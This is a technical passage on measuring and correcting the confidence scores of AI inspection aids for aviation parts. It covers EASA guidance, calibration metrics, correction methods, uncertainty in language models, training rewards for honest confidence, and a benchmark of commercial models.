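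Defining the domain is also difficult. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into a domain for the AI component. An applicant can easily set limits on brightness, but would find "unusual surface marks" much harder to define and monitor.

EASA also wants systems to record enough data for an investigator to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before an incident. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the AI system starts, and the data should show trends over longer periods. These records are especially important when outputs vary. If a summary wrongly cleared a cracked part on Tuesday, an investigator who sends the same request on Friday may get a correct summary. The log might be the only evidence of the error.

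The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance. But it already affects some approvals, because EASA applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements written for a particular product when the ordinary rules do not cover a new feature.

The amount of evidence needed to approve an AI tool should depend on how far people rely on its output. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An inspection aid that gives a second opinion on parts inspectors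 examine anyway would therefore need much less evidence than one whose "no damage" label lets inspectors skip a part.

EASA is preparing binding rules on AI and published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September 10. A second proposal, which EASA planned to issue in 2026 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA completes this process, applicants can use the first proposal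 as a guide to what the agency will probably expect, but the details may change.

On June 3, 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments open until August 12. EASA (2026) presents it as the last concept paper in its current plan for AI. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems, or advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or not involved in the operation. If no one is there to follow the procedures in EXP-18, such a system would have to respond to low confidence by itself, for example by stopping or handing over to a simpler backup.

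Issue 2 of the guidance groups language models with hybrid AI, which combines several approaches, and limits its scope to machine learning and deep learning until later issues. Its objectives clearly cover the inspection aid's labelling model, but it is much less clear that they cover the language model that writes the summary. This gap is significant because a technician may well read the summary more closely than the score.

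## How to measure and correct a confidence score

EASA wants systems to indicate confidence but sets no standard for how accurate that indication must be. The easiest figure to show is the labelling model's top softmax probability. A technician who sees 0.95 beside "no damage" will probably assume that 95 out of 100 such labels are right, but the model's training does not ensure this.

For each training photograph, the software penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.105 when p is 0.90 and 0.010 when p is 0.99. Once the model labels almost every training photograph correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising those probabilities closer to 1. It will make more mistakes on new photographs than on the training ones, but its probabilities may stay nearly as high. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural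 Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that the lowest possible penalty would produce perfectly calibrated scores if the training data were unlimited.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this while training a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its average penalty on those images rose. Its probabilities had become a poorer guide to how often it was right.

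### Comparing scores with outcomes

To check the scores, engineers need photographs that the developer did not use in training, along with an inspector's verdict on each part. They then group the labels by score. Suppose the inspection aid labels 1,000 such photographs. It gives 600 labels a score of 0.95, and 540 of them (90%) are right. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.70, and 240 of them (60%) are right.

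A reliability diagram plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated system, every point lies on the diagonal. The aid's two points are at (0.95, 0.90) and (0.70, 0.60), both below the diagonal, so the aid is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues note, so a group of five can look as important as a group of 500.

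Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group, or bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For the aid, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so an overconfident system and an equally underconfident one get the same ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. The aid's average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.78, so it is overconfident by 0.07.

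### Why calibration is not enough

Giving every label a score of 0.78, the aid's overall accuracy, would reduce ECE to zero, but the technician could not use the scores to judge which labels were more likely to be correct. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes using a constant score like this as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers, as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents. Ties count as half:

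AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

The aid gave 780 right answers and 220 wrong ones, which makes 171,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 540 × 160 = 86,400 pairs, and 70,800 pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 121,800 / 171,600, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a constant score.

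AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If engineers halved every score, it would stay at 0.71 while calibration became much worse.

The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared gap between the score c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A system cannot improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, a score of 0.9 gives an expected squared gap of 0.09, while scores of 0.8 and 1.0 both give 0.10. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) explains that measures with this property, called proper scoring rules, reward a system for giving the true probability.

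The Brier score splits into two parts, a result that *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces to work by Sanders in 1963. If every answer in a group has the same score, the split is:

Brier score = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second, called the refinement error, is small when each group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, so it reflects discrimination. For the aid, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055, and the refinement error is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.1500.

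| Scores shown | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.0055 | 0.1500 | 0.1555 | 0.71 |
| Corrected to 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.1500 | 0.1500 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 for every label | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 | 0.50 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score. The uncorrected scores are more useful to the technician, despite their calibration error.

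The refinement part also depends on how hard the cases are. An aid that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0099, although its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Engineers should therefore compare Brier scores only on the same cases. They should also check the formula, because some studies add up the squared gaps for every possible label.

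### How the bins change the result

Real scores rarely take only two values, so engineers have to decide where one bin ends and the next begins. This choice can change ECE a great deal.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 500 labels score 0.82 and 87% of them are right, while another 500 score 0.98 and 93% are right. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.05 between score and accuracy, so ECE is 0.05. A single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%, so ECE is zero.

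Narrow bins can make accurate scores look wrong. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 labels slightly different scores, all close to 0.80, and each label has about an 80% chance of being right. If engineers divide the labels into 100 bins of ten, some bins will contain six or ten correct labels by chance. The average gap between a bin's score and its share of correct labels will be about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 if all 1,000 labels were in one bin.

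*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias is worse for well-calibrated systems and small test sets. Minderer and colleagues found that the bias could reverse a conclusion. In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

More data helps slowly. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total bias. Even with the best number of bins, this limit shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so halving it would take eight times as many inspected parts.

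ECE figures from different studies are often not comparable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. A department should choose its bins before it sees the results and report how many answers are in each. It should also report the Brier score, which needs no bins.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which adjusts every score with one fitted number, T:

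1. The engineers set aside labelled photographs that the developer did not use in training.
2. They run the finished model on these photographs and record its logits.
3. They try different values of T. For each value, they divide all the logits by T, apply softmax and calculate the average penalty, −log p. They keep the T with the lowest average.
4. From then on, the software divides the logits for every new photograph by this T before it applies softmax.

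Suppose a model has three possible labels with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.87. Dividing the logits by a temperature T of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.67. A T below 1 raises the top probability, which corrects an underconfident model.

Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic as sampling temperature, but the fitted temperature T changes only the score shown beside an answer the model has already chosen.

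Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the top label never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear correction of the logits has this property. With only two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the photographs in the same order of confidence, so the aid's AUROC would stay at 0.71. The scores can become more accurate, but a technician who checks the least confident labels first will find no more errors than before scaling.

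In the inspection example, the best T is about 1.4. It lowers 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.70 to 0.65, and ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.024. Some error remains because the two groups need different values of T. The first needs about 1.3 to reach 0.90, and the second needs about 2.1 to reach 0.60.

The method can fail badly if the engineers set aside too few photographs. If the model happens to label all of them correctly, the penalty keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected scores approach 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1 so that the correction can never make the model more confident. This would also prevent engineers from correcting an underconfident model, so collecting more photographs is better where possible.

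### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits two numbers, a and b. For a model with two labels, it turns the logit z into a corrected probability q:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

If b is zero, this is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. A nonzero b moves all the probabilities towards one label, which helps if the aid reports damage too readily. It can also change the label on a photograph whose probability is close to 0.5.

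Engineers can use the same formula to estimate the chance that a label is right, with z as the gap between the two logits. In the inspection example, setting a to about 0.85 and b to about −0.32 changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.60, which eliminates the error. The fit is perfect because the formula has two adjustable numbers and the example has only two groups.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a label with a higher score is at least as likely to be right as one with a lower score. It fits a series of steps that can rise or stay level. Suppose the aid scores 100 labels at 0.70, another 100 at 0.80 and another 100 at 0.90, and 65, 82 and 78 of them are right, respectively. The 0.90 group was right less often than the 0.80 group, so the method pools the two, and the corrected scores are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.80.

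This flexibility lets isotonic regression correct distortions that one or two numbers cannot, but the method is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes. If the dip from 82 to 78 was due to chance, the aid has lost a real distinction between its second and third groups. The method can also give a label a probability of exactly zero, and *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) points out that the log penalty is infinite if that label is correct.

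Berta and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, and their results favour smooth corrections. They ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score. For two-label problems, Platt scaling on logits was among the three best methods on average. Methods that sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. For one large group of conventional models for tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected scores.

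The best correction method still depends on the model. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression worked best on four of them, and temperature scaling could not correct probabilities that clustered at two separate levels. The department can try several methods, but it should compare them on photographs it did not use to fit the corrections.

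### From Guo et al. to newer networks

A 2017 study by Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular, although Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox. The 2017 study compared corrections on image and text classifiers, and the table shows some of its results.

| Data and network | ECE before | After isotonic regression | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
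| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 4.99% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 images, LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.35% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet images, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 4.77% | 1.86% |
| Car images, ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 4.29% | 2.35% |
| Film reviews in five grades, TreeLSTM | 6.71% | 1.65% | 2.56% |
| Reuters news, DAN-3 | 0.85% | 1.15% | 0.91% |

LeNet-5, a much older and smaller design than the ResNets, was less accurate than ResNet-110 on the same CIFAR-100 images, but its confidence scores were far closer to its accuracy. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to deeper and wider networks and to changes in training practice, but did not claim to have proved the cause. The Reuters scores were already close to accuracy, and both corrections made them slightly worse.

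Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers and found that more accurate networks were not generally less well calibrated, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. Some of the newest, including Vision Transformers, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly less well calibrated on familiar images, but a network's design appeared to matter more than its size.

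Models can also be underconfident, as *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found for three newer image networks on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, but it helped less as the images became less like the originals. On four sets of medical images, however, networks built from convolutions, a traditional design for image processing, were consistently better calibrated than transformers.

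*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that all the general-purpose models it tested that combine images and language were overconfident on questions about medical images, and larger ones were no better. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step reasoning by such models usually worsened the calibration of scores taken from their output probabilities. One model's expected calibration error (ECE) on one test rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But in all 16 comparisons, reasoning improved the calibration of scores based on how often repeated answers agreed.

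A buyer therefore can't tell from a model's age, size or accuracy whether its confidence scores are too high or too low. Photographs of machine parts also seem closer to medical images than to ImageNet, because specialised collections tend to be small, with few labels and many more sound cases than damaged ones. The department has to measure calibration on its own photographs.

### Ensembles and disagreement

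An ensemble can improve accuracy as well as confidence scores. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The software then averages their probabilities.

Averaging the networks' scores usually makes them less confident, because the networks do not all favour the same label equally. This helps if the individual networks are overconfident, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that it typically harms calibration if they are already well calibrated. Correcting each network separately does not solve the problem. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) instead describes averaging first and then applying temperature scaling, so that the correction does not change the ensemble's answer.

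Ensembles may also help show why a score is low. Suppose four networks each give one photograph a 0.5 probability of damage. For a second photograph, two networks give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both photographs, but the networks' probabilities differ only for the second.

The usual interpretation is that the first photograph is ambiguous. It may be blurred, for example, so that even a perfect model could not tell whether the part is damaged. Researchers call this noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement over the second photograph suggests that the training data did not settle the answer, perhaps because it contained few parts of that type. Researchers call this missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains that the two need different remedies. Noise calls for richer data, such as a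 sharper photograph or an ultrasonic scan, while missing knowledge calls for more training examples of that type of part.

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, puts numbers on the two parts. For a probability p of damage, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the averaged probability equals the average entropy of the individual networks plus their disagreement. This total is 1 for both photographs. For the first, the average entropy is 1 and the disagreement is 0. For the second, they are about 0.29 and 0.71.

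Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is an imperfect measure of missing knowledge. The networks share training data and differ only in the random choices made during training. Jain and Bates found that this randomness accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty they could measure, which would explain why ensembles often work well. But Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement can fall to zero while the networks still lack the knowledge they need.

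In an adaptation of Young's example, the inspection aid has been trained only on photographs of steel parts and now has to judge a titanium one. More photographs of steel would not help if they contained no information about how titanium cracks, but inspecting a few titanium parts might settle the question. The networks could all give the same wrong answer about the titanium part, because they learned the same patterns from the same steel parts.

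Disagreement is also a poor way to choose which labels to check. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated a team that can review only 10% of a classifier's answers. The share of errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when answers were ranked by disagreement alone than when they were ranked by the entropy of the average prediction. The networks' probabilities can differ while their average stays clearly on one side of 0.5, and ranking by disagreement alone misses cases where every network gives a probability near 0.5. The simulation used no real classifiers, but the reasoning applies to the aid. A technician with time to check 100 of the day's 1,000 photographs should probably start with those whose average probability is closest to 0.5.

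The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks need about five times as much computing to train and run as one, as well as more memory. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this is often impractical for large models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates, including on unfamiliar images. A department with a limited budget might do better to buy one good model and correct its scores.

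Temperature scaling mainly takes the inspectors' time, because they have to establish the true condition of every part in the photographs set aside. Finding T then takes a computer a fraction of a second. When the developer retrains the model, the engineers have to run those photographs through it again and fit a new T.

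## How confidence is obtained from language models and agents

The inspection aid's labelling model chooses between two labels, so its probability for "no damage" at least refers to the claim the technician cares about. The language model that writes the summary assigns probabilities only to tokens. To get a confidence score for the summary, engineers have to calculate one from those probabilities, ask the model for one, or compare several summaries of the same part.

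### Token probabilities

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. It measures how likely the model is to write that sentence, not how likely the sentence is to be true. Suppose a model will write one of ten equally likely summaries, all of which report a crack near the upper bolt. Each summary has a probability of only 10%, even though the model is certain to report the crack. A high probability can also mislead. After "a crack near the upper", the token "bolt" may have a probability close to 1 because few other words fit, whether or not the part is cracked.

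Length also distorts a sentence's probability as a measure of confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.36 and a 40-token sentence has a probability of 0.13. Engineers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

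The wording problem mostly disappears when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. The models had to see the options first, because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would have split the probability. A version that Anthropic had trained further to be a helpful assistant was badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The department could do the same by having every summary end with a lettered recommendation and recording the letter's probability.

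Token probabilities are harder to use as confidence measures for reasoning models. Once a model's reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the probability of writing "B" is close to 1, even if the reasoning was doubtful. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the average probability of the answer's tokens as a confidence measure. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, it had the highest AUROC of the methods compared (0.72), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36. On mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

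Token probabilities cost almost nothing to collect, but suppliers often withhold them for their leading models.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also asked the model to judge its own answer. After the model answers a question, they put the question and answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "A", which they call P(True), is the confidence score. Because one token stands for the truth of the whole answer, different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability.

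Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the models' answers in general. However, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% unless the prompt included examples of answers already marked true or false. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly with short answers. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people. This is a basic weakness of the method, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer as true.

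P(True) needs one short extra request and access to token probabilities. Asking the model to include its confidence in its answer, as a number from 0 to 100, needs neither. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method because it works with any supplier's model.

The number is generated text, though, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues collected ten answers per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) similarly found that models mostly use a few round numbers. A department might therefore find that raising its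 confidence cutoff from 91 to 94 changes nothing, while raising it from 94 to 96 changes a great deal.

### Sampling and counting agreement

Engineers can also generate several answers to the same request and count how many agree. If a crack appears in seven of ten summaries, "crack" gets a score of 0.7. The variation that makes language models hard to test is useful here, because a finding that changes with the random seed is probably unreliable.

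The method only works if the answers can vary. With greedy decoding and a fixed order of addition, all ten summaries would be identical and agreement would be 100% for every part. The temperature also affects the score. In the earlier example, "crack" had a probability of 0.665 at a temperature of 1 and 0.867 at 0.5, so halving the temperature would raise the average agreement from about 67% to 87% without making the model more accurate. Engineers therefore have to keep the sampling settings fixed and compare the scores with inspectors' findings, as they would for any other confidence score.

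Counting is easy for single words or letters, but ten summaries may use ten different wordings. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping them by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further:

1. The software samples several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. A language model compares pairs of answers. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other.
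3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability of each group, pₖ, is its share of the answers:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose seven of ten summaries report a crack, two report a scratch and one reports no damage. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16

The entropy would be 0 if all ten summaries had the same meaning and 3.32 if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings would always give 3.32, even if they all reported the same crack. Entropy can rank summaries from most to least consistent, but it isn't the chance that a summary is right. To turn it into a confidence score, engineers have to fit a correction such as isotonic regression to cases with known outcomes.

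The grouping rule can be too strict. "A hairline crack near the upper bolt" implies "a crack near the upper bolt", but not the reverse, so the rule would put the two in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The inspection department might do better to group summaries by the action they recommend.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. Farquhar and colleagues observed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

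A summary usually makes several claims, some of which may be wrong. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared their meanings with the original claim. The method detected errors in GPT-4's short biographies better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. But it takes a lot of computing. A summary with five claims and two questions per claim would need 30 extra answers, plus the comparisons between them.

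Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compared several methods on trivia questions using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | A few tokens | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | One short request | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.316 | 0.780 |
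| Agreement between samples | Several more answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |

Agreement did best on both measures. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers nearly as well but were far too high, which a correction such as Platt scaling could probably fix. Asking the model directly took little compute but barely helped the researchers identify wrong answers. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) also found that agreement predicted failures much better than the token probabilities of a single answer.

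Agreement between answers is a poor measure of confidence when a model keeps making the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy will be 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. In the clinical test described earlier, counting agreement between the five prompts would have given full confidence to all 77 answers that Gemma 2 got wrong in the same way each time. If the inspection aid's language model always describes a certain kind of crack as a scratch, operators can find the error only by comparing its descriptions with inspectors' findings, not by taking more samples.

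### Training a model to give honest confidence

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Answering "I don't know" therefore scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence given with an answer, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence carries no penalty.

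Damani and colleagues add a Brier term. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is y − (q − y)². For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is:

E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct, so the model still has an incentive to give its best answer. With p = 0.6, the model earns an average of 0.36 if it reports 0.6 and 0.20 if it claims certainty. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct could earn at most 0.09 on average.

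Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn as much as a correct answer with full confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem, because that penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, even with its confidence correctly stated as 20%, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if given zero confidence.

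Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. On the type of question used in training, adding the Brier term reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy (62.1% with the term, 63.0% without). Averaged over six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced ECE on the training type of question only from 0.37 to 0.34, much less than changing the reward did.

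Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni et al.) uses a logarithmic reward but avoids the incentive to answer wrongly by generating the answer first and training only the confidence that follows. On the trivia questions in the table above, it reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Training took seven days on one GPU, but afterwards each score requires only a few tokens.

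Rewarding Doubt also tested a probe, a small separate model that predicts from the language model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. The probe's ECE on the trivia questions was 0.019, slightly lower than that of the model trained with Rewarding Doubt, but the probe adapted less well to new subjects. On medical questions, its ECE was 0.210, compared with 0.115 for the trained model. On common-sense questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.293, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.282, although its AUROC was higher.

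*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one confidence score before reasoning and another after answering. The model makes several attempts at each training question. Brier-type rewards compare the first score with the share of attempts that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. The table shows results for the second score from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics but not on the trivia or obscure factual questions.

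| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, trivia | ECE, obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

CALIBER was best calibrated on all three sets, but the model answered only about 5% of the obscure questions correctly. Its ECE of 0.296 on those questions implies an average confidence of about 35%. That is much better than the correctness-only model's average of about 84%, but an operator who believed the 35% would still expect seven times as many correct answers as they got.

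Wang and colleagues explain why it is hard to teach a model to give low confidence scores. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the scores it gives. If it almost never gives a confidence of 0.3, it almost never earns the reward for it, even on questions where 0.3 would be right. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, a Qwen model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

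Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model examples of a wide range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the target is 0.8 for each correct answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The researchers then select the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence scores from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers.

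Adding CalibSFT before Damani and colleagues' training reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. It also improved AUROC on both groups. Without CalibSFT, the training still raised average AUROC on the mathematics sets from 0.72 to 0.82 in Wang and colleagues' own results, although they write that discrimination does not improve in that case. The main reason to use CalibSFT is therefore that it improves training that is already useful.

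These experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters, and the errors on unfamiliar subjects remained large.

### Confidence scores from commercial models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence in larger commercial models. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter of the questions are unknowable without access to a particular object or event, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest test spatial reasoning, precise calculation and recall of exact words from well-known texts. The researchers put every question to 15 models three times and asked for a probability with each answer.

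The main measure was the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores among the models, at 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875.

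The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and the proportion of answers that are right. The fourth column below, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the Brier score each tester would have had by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

| Tester | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
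| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The top three had almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than the volunteer, who was better at recognising which answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 answered two-thirds of the questions correctly but scored worse than the guessing baseline, though its confidence scores were still somewhat informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence scores were less accurate than a constant figure would have been.

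Small differences in the ranking mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.012 across the three runs, and the only volunteer took the test once. The model rankings are also dated, because the newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5. Newer models are not always better calibrated. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

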